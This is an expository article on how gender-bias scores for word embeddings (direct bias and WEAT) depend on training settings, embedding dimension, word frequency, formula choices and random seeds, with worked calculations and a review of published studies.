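# Reporting Bias Scores for Word Embeddings: Training Settings, Confidence Intervals and the Meaning of Absolute Values

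## How bias in word embeddings is scored, and what the 2019 proposal asked for

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a corpus (a large body of text) by tracking which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so software for web search or for sorting CVs can use the closeness of two vectors as a rough measure of how close the words are in meaning. Larger neural networks have since taken over much of this work, but Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, still see uses for fixed word vectors where data or computing power is limited, and where researchers want a model they can interpret.

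Word vectors are trained on text that people wrote, so they also carry the associations in that text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* with vectors trained on Google News. The same vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with *queen* completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*. A bias metric condenses associations like these into one number, which depends on the corpus but also on the training settings, the words the analyst chooses and the formula. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) therefore asked researchers to publish the training settings and a measure of uncertainty with any score.

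### How a program learns word vectors

Two training methods account for nearly all the vectors discussed here. One is skip-gram, part of the word2vec software, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, developed at Google. The program slides a window along the text. At each position it takes the word in the centre and adjusts the vectors so that the centre word predicts its actual neighbours a little better. In symbols, training maximises the average of log p(neighbour | centre word) over all neighbours up to c places to the left or right, where c is the window size. The probability grows with the dot product of two vectors, one for the centre word and one for the neighbour. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.)

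Computing that probability exactly would mean summing over the whole vocabulary, often between 100,000 and 10 million words, at every step. Mikolov and colleagues therefore proposed negative sampling, in which the program learns to tell the real neighbour from k words drawn at random. They recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They also thin out very common words, dropping each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's relative frequency and t is a threshold around 0.00001. A word that makes up one per cent of the corpus therefore loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences. Words that appear fewer than five times in their corpus get no vector.

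GloVe, the other method, counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table of how often each word j occurs in the context of each word i. The useful information, they argue, lies in ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion words (strictly tokens, which include punctuation), *solid* is 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is less than a tenth as probable, while for *water* and *fashion* the ratio sits close to one. To build such ratios into the geometry, GloVe looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

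(vector of i) · (context vector of j) + bᵢ + bⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is the count and the two b terms are adjustable constants, one for each word. ("Bias" is the usual technical name for these constants and has nothing to do with stereotypes.) The fit minimises squared errors, with less weight on pairs that occur together fewer than 100 times. Two words that stand d places apart add only 1/d to their count. Training begins from random numbers and visits the entries of the table in random order, and the published vector for a word is the sum of its two fitted vectors.

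Word2vec and GloVe both leave the user to choose many settings, called hyper-parameters, before training. The obvious ones are the number of dimensions (how many numbers each vector has), the window size, the cut-off for rare words, the number of passes over the data, and the random seed, which fixes the random choices. Mikolov and colleagues say that the model architecture, the vector size, the rate at which common words are dropped and the window size matter most for performance. Pennington and colleagues remark that comparing GloVe with word2vec is hard because of "many parameters that have a strong effect on performance". Performance here mostly means accuracy on word analogies, and neither paper looked at bias.

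Reporting that a model was trained with default values helps only if the reader knows which software's defaults were used. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) set the vectors to 300 dimensions and otherwise kept the software's defaults, which for the skip-gram program in the Gensim library meant five passes over the text. The word2vec function in Apache Spark, a system for processing large data sets, defaults to one pass, according to its documentation. The table lists these settings alongside two GloVe configurations trained on Wikipedia and the Gigaword news archive.

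| Setting | GloVe, 2014 (Pennington and colleagues) | GloVe, 2024 vectors (Carlson and colleagues) | Skip-gram in Gensim (Du and colleagues) | word2vec defaults (Apache Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | several, up to 300 for the main results | 50, 100, 200 and 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Window | 10 words each side | 10 words each side | 5 | 5 |
| Rare words | keep the 400,000 most frequent | drop below 20 occurrences | drop below 5 | drop below 5 |
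| Passes | 50 below 300 dimensions, otherwise 100 | 50 for 50 and 100 dimensions, otherwise 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Training seed | none given | 2024 (123 for 50 dimensions) | 32 different seeds | set by the user |

Many researchers who study bias download finished vectors instead of making these choices themselves, and the settings used to train those vectors may be poorly documented. Carlson and colleagues concede that the 2014 GloVe vectors, among the most widely used, "were not carefully documented as to the exact data versions and preprocessing". For their new vectors, they report the date of the Wikipedia download, the version of the program that split the text into words, and their use of two copies of Gigaword to balance Wikipedia's growth.

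### Cosine similarity and direct bias

Nearly every bias metric for embeddings rests on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (1, 0) has a cosine of about 0.71 with both (1, 1) and (3, 3).

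Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias as a measure of how strongly supposedly neutral words align with a gender direction. The analyst first picks defining pairs, words that differ mainly in gender. The team used three pairs of pronouns (*she–he*, *her–his* and *herself–himself*), two pairs of family words (*mother–father* and *daughter–son*), the names *Mary–John*, and the general pairs *woman–man*, *girl–boy*, *female–male* and *gal–guy*. Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gives ten difference vectors. These are not parallel, because words can have other uses (*man* is also an exclamation and a verb) and each pair brings its own associations. Some pairs also track gender better than others. The team took words that crowd-workers had named as gendered by definition and sorted them by which member of a pair they lay closer to. They classified 92 per cent correctly with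 *she–he* and 75 per cent with *Mary–John*.

The next step reduces the ten differences to one direction, g, by taking their first principal component, which is the line along which a collection of vectors varies most. Standard software for principal components subtracts the average before it looks for variation. All ten differences run roughly from *he* to *she*, so their average is the direction the analyst wants, and a reimplementation that relies on the standard software can lose that direction. Mirzaev and colleagues avoid this by entering every difference twice, once with each sign, so that the average is zero. The debiasing procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues gets the same result by measuring each word from the midpoint of its pair, since x − (x + y)/2 is half of x − y, and y − (x + y)/2 is the same half with its sign reversed. The analyst must also choose whether to scale the differences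 to equal length first, because longer differences otherwise have more influence on the component.

With g in hand, the analyst takes a list N of words that ought to be neutral, usually occupations, and averages:

direct bias = (1/|N|) × the sum over all words w in N of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where |N| is the number of words in the list. The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 1 a word counts in proportion to its lean. At c = 0 any lean at all counts as 1, which Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest for settings such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. The vertical bars matter as well. Suppose three occupations have cosines of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 with g. Their plain average is zero, because the female and male leanings cancel, but their direct bias at c = 1 is 0.2. For 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direct bias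 of 0.08 at c = 1, and took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The other standard metric, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people pair concepts. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) described it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The final version of the paper came out in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Instead of a direction, WEAT uses four word lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In one of their tests, X contains eight male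 first names, Y contains eight female first names, A contains words about careers, and B contains words about family.

The calculation starts from a single target word w. Its association is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies closer to A. (If A and B hold one word each, say *he* and *she*, this is cos(w, he) − cos(w, she). Du and colleagues label that formula "Direct Bias / Word Association", although it differs from the direct bias just defined, so a report that gives only the metric's name can mislead.)

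The test statistic adds up the associations of all words in X and subtracts the sum for Y. The effect size, which is the number most papers quote, compares averages and rescales them:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Caliskan and colleagues report an effect size of 1.81 for the test with names, careers and family, and 1.50 for the test that compares flowers with insects, using pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. Both figures come from the 2014 GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. These vectors are part of the set that Carlson and colleagues call poorly documented.

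The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the test statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger statistic than the original grouping. If X and Y did not differ in their associations, many splits would have a larger statistic. Both versions of the paper are slightly inconsistent here, since the prose describes permuting the attribute words while the formula splits the target words.

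### A worked example

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) give an example that can be computed by hand in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*. X contains *he* and *man*, Y contains *woman* and *she*, and the attribute sets A and B have two words each. The cosines of *he* are 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the words in B, so its association is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other associations are 0.3 for *man*, −0.6 for *woman* and −0.3 for *she*.

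The mean for X is 0.4 and the mean for Y is −0.45, a difference of 0.85. The mean of all four associations is −0.025, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.7875. To get the standard deviation, the analyst must choose whether to divide this sum by n, the number of words, or by n − 1, as statisticians do when they estimate the spread of a population from a sample. Dividing by n gives a variance of 0.1969, a standard deviation of 0.444 and an effect size of about 1.92. Dividing by n − 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.512 and an effect size of about 1.66. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print 1.93, which is the result of dividing by n and rounding the standard deviation to 0.44 before calculating the effect size.

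The four vectors and the attribute words are the same in both cases, so the gap between 1.92 and 1.66 comes entirely from dividing by n or by n − 1 in the standard deviation, which the formula above does not specify. Papers differ on this. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues state in a footnote that the effect size can be at most 2.0, which fits division by n. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the "sample standard deviation", which ordinarily means division by n − 1. The discrepancy shrinks as the lists grow, from about 3 per cent with 16 target words to about 1 per cent with 50. It will rarely overturn a finding, but anyone trying to reproduce a published score to two decimals needs to know which version the paper used.

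The ceiling of 2 follows from splitting the variance into a part between the groups and a part within them. Let D be the difference between the two group means. When X and Y are the same size, the overall mean is halfway between the group means, so each is |D|/2 away from it. The variance over all words, dividing by n, is then D²/4 plus the average variance within the groups. In the example, that is 0.1806 + 0.0163 = 0.1969, as before. Since the variance within the groups cannot be negative, the standard deviation is at least |D|/2, and the effect size, D divided by the standard deviation, always lies between −2 and 2. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove the same bound by another route in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. They add that the effect size reaches 2 or −2 only when the words within each group all have the same association. If every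 word in both groups has the same association, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

The maximum effect size depends on how the standard deviation is calculated and on the lengths of the target lists. Dividing by n − 1 lowers the maximum to 1.73 for four target words in total and 1.94 for sixteen. Lists of unequal length raise it. With five words in X and fifteen in Y, dividing by n, the effect size could reach 2.31. Unequal lists occur especially outside English, where a translated list may lose words. They also affect the test statistic, because a sum over more words tends to be larger. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies WEAT across languages, changes the statistic for that reason.

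The p-value is ambiguous in a similar way. Four words can be split into two ordered pairs in six ways, and the test statistics are 1.7 for the original grouping and 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.7 for the rest. The published formula counts only splits whose statistic is strictly greater than the original's, which gives 0 out of 6. The accompanying text refers to an "observed (or greater)" difference, which also counts the original grouping and gives 1 out of 6, or 0.17. The same result can therefore look certain or unremarkable, depending on which definition is used. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits, so counting the original makes little difference.

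### What Mirzaev and colleagues asked for

Mirzaev and colleagues, most of them then at the software company Workday, studied direct bias and found that it depended heavily on the number of dimensions. They then made their requests in the abstract and the concluding remarks, some more strongly than others.

The 2019 proposal is firmest about the training configuration. It describes reporting an average score without a "complete account for model configuration" as "suspect", and it calls detailed information on the hyper-parameters necessary whenever someone reports or discusses scores for a corpus. The abstract explains that a score may reflect the particular set of vectors trained on a text more than the text itself, so nobody should present it as the canonical measure of that text.

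Mirzaev and colleagues make a milder request about uncertainty. They say publications "would benefit from" including the variance or confidence intervals of the metric under term sampling, "if the absolute values of the metric must be published". Term sampling means treating the word list as one draw from many reasonable lists and measuring how the score varies from draw to draw. Nobody can show that a given set of defining pairs or neutral words is the right one, so it is more honest to treat the set as a sample. The concluding remarks use the phrase "bias-term sampling", which could refer to the defining pairs alone, but Mirzaev and colleagues also resampled the neutral words in their own calculation, and the wider reading makes more sense. They would evidently prefer researchers to rank corpora under one fixed configuration, and to include an interval if they do publish an absolute value.

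Under the 2019 proposal, anyone who compares scores from vectors trained with different hyper-parameters must explicitly take those differences into account. This allows such comparisons, but it rules out judging which corpus is more sexist just by comparing scores from different papers. The concluding remarks extend the warning to engineers who choose the embedding with the lowest score. They should first find out how the metric changes with dimension, since a low score may reflect only that.

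The best-known direct bias score meets only some of these requests. Bolukbasi and colleagues name the corpus, the algorithm, the number of dimensions, the ten word pairs and the occupation list behind their score of 0.08. However, they downloaded pretrained vectors, so they did not choose the window or the other training settings. They also report no confidence interval for the score.

The requests do not mention the random seed by name, although a "complete account" of the configuration would presumably include it, and an interval from resampled words does not show how much the score would change with a different seed. The requests also do not cover the formula, which WEAT leaves more open than direct bias does. Mirzaev and colleagues wrote only about direct bias, but extending their requests to WEAT is easy to defend because WEAT takes its cosines from the same kind of vectors and its word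 lists are just as much a matter of choice.

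## How embedding dimension and other training settings change the score

Mirzaev and colleagues based their requests mainly on experiments with one setting, the number of dimensions. They trained skip-gram vectors of different sizes on a sample of about 23,000 Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and measured how far profession names lie along the gender direction. At 256 dimensions the results look sensible, with *commander* on the male side and *nurse* on the female side. But as the number of dimensions rises, scores across the whole list shrink towards zero, and direct bias falls too.

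Public GloVe vectors trained on Twitter, Wikipedia and web pages show the same decline. In many cases, the number of dimensions affected direct bias more than the choice of corpus or the choice of words did.

The order of the professions is more stable than their scores. Mirzaev and colleagues compared the rankings at each pair of vector sizes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Rankings from small vectors were unstable, but those from vectors with at least 128 dimensions agreed much more closely. That threshold comes from one small corpus and one list of professions, so it may differ for other data.

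The ranking of whole corpora is less reliable because Twitter's position relative to Wikipedia changes with the dimension. If extra dimensions shrank every corpus's score by the same factor, the order would stay the same, so either the scores fall at different rates in different corpora or the random seed accounts for some of the change in order.

### Why cosines shrink as dimensions rise

Much of the decline follows from geometry. The cosine between two random vectors is often far from zero in two or three dimensions, but in several hundred dimensions the vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. *Inference of the 3D pressure field exerted by a single cell* (2026), a paper on cell mechanics, includes a short version of the proof in an appendix.

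If we rotate the space so that the first of two random vectors points along the first axis, its cosine with the second vector, x, is x₁/‖x‖, the first coordinate of x divided by its length. When the d coordinates of x are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the squared length of x is a sum of d squares that average s² each, so its length is close to s√d for large d. The cosine is therefore about x₁/(s√d), which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d.

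Direct bias averages absolute values, and the average absolute value of a bell curve around zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. This gives

expected |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd)) ≈ 0.8/√d

The exact value is Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. It follows from a more general formula in *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020). The approximation is within about 1 per cent of the exact value at 25 dimensions and gets closer as the dimension increases.

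A list of professions with no connection to gender would therefore still get a direct bias above zero, because each profession would lean slightly to one side by chance and absolute values do not cancel. The score would be about 0.16 at 25 dimensions, 0.08 at 100 and 0.046 at 300. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported 0.08 for the 300-dimensional Google News vectors, which is about 1.7 times the value for random directions.

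Mirzaev and colleagues write that direct bias "decays exponentially" with dimension, but they fit no curve, and the geometry implies a decline proportional to 1/√d instead. Under an exponential law, the score would halve each time a fixed number of dimensions, such as 75, was added. Under the 1/√d law, halving the score takes four times as many dimensions. The table shows how quickly the two laws diverge, even when they give the same scores at 25 and 100 dimensions.

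| Dimensions | Random directions, √(2/(πd)) | Exponential curve through the values at 25 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 50 | 0.113 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| 300 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| 512 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

"Exponentially" probably means "steeply" here. If someone corrected a score for dimension using an exponential, the correction would be far off at high dimensions.

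### How real word vectors differ from random directions

To support the geometric explanation, Mirzaev and colleagues measured the average absolute cosine of 1,000 random word pairs at each dimension. It fell as the dimension rose, as the calculation predicts. The vertical axis labels on their chart run from 0.07 to 0.30, a factor of about four. Between the smallest dimension on the chart (25) and the largest (512), the average would fall by a factor of 4.5 under the 1/√d law and by a factor of about 90 under the exponential curve in the table. This check is rough because the chart combines several corpora and the axis labels are not exact readings.

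The real cosines are also larger than the calculation predicts. Random directions would average 0.035 at 512 dimensions, half of 0.07, the lowest value labelled on the chart. They would average 0.07 at about 130 dimensions, so the word vectors behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than they do.

One reason is that word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Elekes, Schäler and Böhm (2017), in *On the Various Semantics of Similarity in Word Embedding Models*, found that few word pairs in a skip-gram model have a negative cosine, and concluded that the words occupy one dense region of the space. If all the vectors share a component, their average cosine is positive, and adding dimensions does not bring it to zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore limits the near-right-angle result to vectors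 without such a dominant average. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) uses whitening, which evens out the spread of the vectors, before the test.

Direct bias is partly protected from this effect because subtracting *he* from *she* removes what the two vectors have in common, so the gender direction should contain little of the shared component. The numbers for random word pairs are therefore only a rough guide to how direct bias would change.

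Cosines between closely related words fall more slowly with dimension than the 1/√d law predicts. In *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding*, Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury (2016) looked for a cosine above which a search engine could treat two words as near-synonyms. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and set the threshold so that words had 1.6 neighbours on average, matching the average number of synonyms in the WordNet dictionary. The threshold was 0.818 at 100 dimensions, 0.756 at 200, 0.708 at 300 and 0.675 at 400. Under the 1/√d law it would have halved between 100 and 400 dimensions, but it fell by only 17 per cent.

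Extra dimensions therefore seem to shrink accidental similarity much faster than real similarity. If gender associations behave in the same way, much of the decline in direct bias comes from reduced noise in the score, and the stereotypes themselves change little. Mirzaev and colleagues likewise call the decline "merely an effect" of how cosines behave in many dimensions. They did not test whether an application built on larger vectors treats men and women more equally, which would be more direct evidence.

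They also ask whether vectors with many dimensions and a low score would "regain their measurable bias" after projection into a smaller space. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) largely answers this question for random projections. After projection to q dimensions, a cosine of ρ scatters around ρ with a variance of about (1 − ρ²)²/q when q is large. Suppose every profession has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, and someone projects the vectors down to 25 dimensions. The formula is only approximate for so few dimensions, but it gives the cosines a standard deviation of about 0.2. This noise alone doubles the direct bias, which is the average absolute cosine, from 0.08 to about 0.17. If every cosine had been exactly zero, the average would still rise to about 0.16. A higher score after a random projection is therefore not evidence that the original vectors had a hidden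 bias.

### Why a common factor cancels out of WEAT

The WEAT effect size responds differently to shrinking cosines. Suppose that a change of dimension multiplies every cosine by the same positive number k. Direct bias, at the usual strictness of c = 1, is also multiplied by k. In WEAT, each target word's association s becomes k times as large, and so do the difference between the two group means and the standard deviation over all target words. The effect size divides one by the other:

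(k × difference) / (k × standard deviation) = difference / standard deviation

In the earlier example with *he*, *man*, *woman* and *she*, halving every cosine cuts the difference between the groups from 0.85 to 0.425 and the standard deviation from 0.444 to 0.222, so the effect size is still 1.92. The p-value does not change either, because the test statistic halves for every possible split of the words. Adding a constant to every cosine also leaves the effect size and p-value unchanged, because the constant cancels when one attribute set's average is subtracted from the other's.

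*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* used 75 dimensions for a small corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, and 200 for a larger one. By the 1/√d law, random cosines would be about 1.6 times as large in the 75-dimensional vectors, so direct bias scores from the two sets of vectors would be hard to compare. The study measured WEAT effect sizes, which avoid this particular problem.

The WEAT effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, not how large their associations are, so very small associations can produce a value near 2 if they are consistent. It can also miss bias altogether. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives a case in which *secretary* and *engineer* both lean towards the same gender by the same amount. WEAT detects no bias because the two words' associations do not differ.

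Results from Elekes and colleagues are consistent with the cosines of most real word pairs changing by a common factor. They trained models of several sizes on a billion words of text, using the continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) version of word2vec, which predicts a word from its neighbours. More dimensions made the distribution of cosines narrower. After they rescaled the distributions to the same mean and standard deviation, a statistical test on samples of 1,000 values found no significant difference between them. But two models can have the same overall distribution even if many word pairs have changed places in the ranking by cosine, and a sample of 1,000 would contain few of the close neighbours whose cosines Rekabsaz and colleagues found to shrink more slowly. If changing the dimension only rescaled the cosines, WEAT scores would be the same at every size.

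### WEAT scores from 20 to 1,000 dimensions

Bias scores change with embedding dimension. Rai and Awekar (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained CBOW vectors on English Wikipedia at 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 dimensions. They did the same with fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words. For each method, they ran eight WEAT tests at all seven sizes, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each test's seven scores and their correlation with the number of dimensions. The table gives results for five of the eight tests.

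| Test | word2vec mean | word2vec SD | word2vec correlation | fastText mean | fastText SD | fastText correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.12 | 0.55 | −0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.63 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.52 | 0.23 | −0.63 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.85 | 0.04 | −0.84 | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
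| Science and arts, male and female terms | 1.26 | 0.36 | −0.56 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Mental and physical disease, temporary and permanent | 1.55 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Rai and Awekar conclude that bias varies considerably with dimension but follows no uniform pattern. The difference between methods is even more striking. On the test with names, careers and family, word2vec averages 1.85 in the expected direction, while fastText averages −0.49 on the same corpus.

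For word2vec, the flowers test and the names test have almost the same correlation with dimension, −0.85 and −0.84, but the standard deviations show that their scores change by very different amounts. A straight line fitted to the flowers scores would fall from about 1.5 at 20 dimensions to less than 0.2 at 1,000, leaving little of one of the best-known associations in the field. For the names test, the line would fall by only about 0.1. The names score of 1.85 is also close to the maximum of 2, where the effect size has little room to change.

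The evidence for a trend in either direction is weak. With seven data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only two of the eight word2vec correlations and one of the eight fastText correlations do. The dimensions tested are also unevenly spaced. The 1,000-dimension model alone accounts for about two thirds of the variance in dimension, so the correlations depend heavily on how that one model happened to turn out. Six of the eight word2vec correlations are clearly negative, but they are not independent evidence of a general decline because all eight come from the same seven models.

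Rai and Awekar trained one model at each size, rather than several with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from dimension and how much from chance. They also state that WEAT scores, including the means in their table, range from −1 to 1, but several of those means exceed 1. The figures are presumably effect sizes, which can exceed 1, but the mistake leaves some doubt about which formula they used.

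Their results for BERT and ELMo are even harder to interpret. These neural networks give a word a different vector in each sentence, so Rai and Awekar placed the test words in simple template sentences. They compared five published versions of BERT, from 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and three of ELMo. Two of the BERT correlations are around −0.9, but the smaller versions also have fewer layers, and any difference between the versions could be responsible. One ELMo correlation is 0.93, but it is based on three points, far too few to establish a trend.

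The study shows that WEAT scores vary across these models. Rescaled cosines cannot explain this variation, so the relative positions of the words must also have changed. Using WEAT instead of direct bias removes one known effect of dimension, but a report still needs to state the number of dimensions.

### Window size, negative samples, smoothing and context vectors

Bias researchers have studied the other settings less than dimension, but it is well established that these settings matter for embeddings in general. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) found that much of the apparent advantage of neural embeddings over older counting methods came from design choices and settings.

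Some settings raise or lower cosines in general, and so could change any score that depends on their size. Elekes and colleagues trained skip-gram, CBOW and GloVe on the same text with the same dimension, window and vocabulary, and skip-gram generally produced higher cosines than the other two. Window size made little difference, except that a one-word window gave a higher average. Vocabulary size hardly mattered up to 500,000 words, but with two million, which included many typing errors and fragments, the distribution of cosines became wider and lopsided. A report should therefore state the cut-off for rare words even if none of the test words is rare.

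Changing the number of negative samples, k, does not simply rescale the cosines, so the argument about a common factor does not show that WEAT will stay the same. *IMAGINATOR* (2023), drawing on earlier work by Levy and Goldberg, explains that skip-gram training in effect fits vectors whose dot products match pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus log k. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Raising k from 1 to 5 lowers every target dot product by about 1.6, and raising it from 1 to 15 lowers every target by about 2.7.

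Smoothing changes how often the program draws each word as a negative sample. Word2vec raises word frequencies to the power of 0.75 before drawing, as *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) describes, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another is only 1,000 times as likely to be drawn. With an exponent of 1 there is no smoothing, and words are drawn in proportion to their frequency.

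The last choice is whether to add each word's context vector to its main vector. GloVe does this by default, but word2vec normally does not.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, varied all four settings in one experiment. They tried windows of 2, 5 and 10 words, with and without added context vectors, for a total of six combinations for GloVe. For skip-gram and fastText, they also tried 1, 5 and 15 negative samples and smoothing exponents of 0.75 and 1, for a total of 36 combinations per method. The default vector size was 300 dimensions throughout.

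Valentini and colleagues trained all of these models on a version of English Wikipedia with its words in random order. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but makes its neighbours random, so the models have no real associations to learn. They sorted the words into groups by frequency and measured the average cosine between words from each pair of groups. If cosines depended only on meaning, these averages would all be about the same.

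Cosine similarities differed with word frequency in all 78 training settings. Frequent words had high cosines with one another in all three methods, while the pattern for rarer words varied by method. A regression found no setting that reliably strengthened or weakened the link between frequency and cosine. The regression used 156 observations, twice the number of settings, with no explanation given. More training did not reduce the influence of frequency either. In skip-gram, the vectors of rare words seem to stay near their random starting points during the first pass, and frequency becomes more prominent in the geometry with each further pass.

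An analyst therefore cannot expect to remove the influence of frequency by choosing different values from this range. Window size and the number of negative samples may still affect bias scores, which Valentini and colleagues did not compute across the 78 settings.

### What word frequency does to gender scores

Frequency matters for gender scores because *he* is more common than *she*, with 11.8 million occurrences compared with 3.5 million in the 2021 English Wikipedia. If frequent words have high cosines with one another regardless of meaning, a common word may look male just because of this difference.

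Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, using WEAT's formula for a single word with eight female and eight male words as the attribute sets. In the published GloVe vectors, about the 3,000 most frequent words had male scores on average, and less frequent words had female ones. In the Google News vectors, scores shifted strongly towards male in the 100 most frequent words.

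To test whether frequent words score as more male because they appear in more male contexts, the team also trained vectors on five randomly shuffled copies of Wikipedia. Shuffled text has no gender bias, so the correct score for every word is zero. Average scores still became more male as frequency rose, for both skip-gram and GloVe, and the shift was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words again scored as female with GloVe.

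Valentini and colleagues (2022) showed how far this can distort the scores of particular words. They randomly deleted sentences containing *he* from the original Wikipedia text, reducing the word's frequency from about 12 million to one million, then 100,000, then 10,000. The frequency of *she* hardly changed. Random deletion should not change the typical contexts of *he*, so a sound measure of association would stay roughly constant. They then scored more than 4,000 English words by subtracting each word's cosine with *he* from its cosine with *she*.

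GloVe scores changed the most. Frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the other. When *he* became rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. With skip-gram, the problem affected only very frequent words. With fastText, every word in the test eventually had a female score. Similar distortions appeared with *african* and *european* and with *rich* and *poor*, so the problem extends beyond gender.

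WEAT's effect size does not reliably remove the influence of word frequency. It stays the same when a change affects all cosines equally, but frequency affects some words more than others. If the words in X are common and those in Y are rare, GloVe may place one set closer to *he* and the other closer to *she* for that reason alone. Neither study tested direct bias, but it probably has the same weakness, because the difference between the vectors for *she* and *he* will partly reflect the difference in their frequencies.

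The effect also complicates comparisons between corpora, even when the embeddings are trained with identical settings. If one corpus mentions men three times as often as women and another mentions them equally often, their scores could differ even if both describe the two sexes in the same way. The imbalance is itself a kind of bias, but counting words is a simpler way to measure it. Reporting the frequencies of the defining and target words in each corpus lets readers judge whether word frequency could explain a difference in scores.

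Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies of the two sides balance. Both are difficult with long lists because every word has its own frequency. The 2023 study also considers a score that doesn't use embeddings. This score is the logarithm of how much more often a word occurs near the female words than near the male words, relative to how common each set is. On shuffled text, it showed no clear link with frequency, though it skewed slightly male at all frequencies. However, it is noisy for rare words, and it counts only words that occur together, so an analyst may have to list synonyms that an embedding would have picked up automatically.

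## How random seeds, scoring formulas and the text sample change the score

Two people can train word vectors on the same text with the same settings and still get different bias scores. Skip-gram and GloVe both start from random vectors, and skip-gram also randomly selects the negative samples and which occurrences of common words to leave out. The order of the examples also affects skip-gram's results because it adjusts the vectors as it moves through the text. Even two runs with the same random seed can differ slightly if several processors share the work and finish in a different order.

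Many different sets of vectors can also fit the text equally well. As Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) explain in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, the skip-gram objective depends only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transposed inverse of A, those dot products stay the same. The cosines between word vectors also stay the same if A is a rotation, but they can change if A stretches the space more in one direction than another. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but doubling the first coordinate gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. The basic objective doesn't rule out such stretching, so the cosines depend partly on where training starts and how it proceeds.

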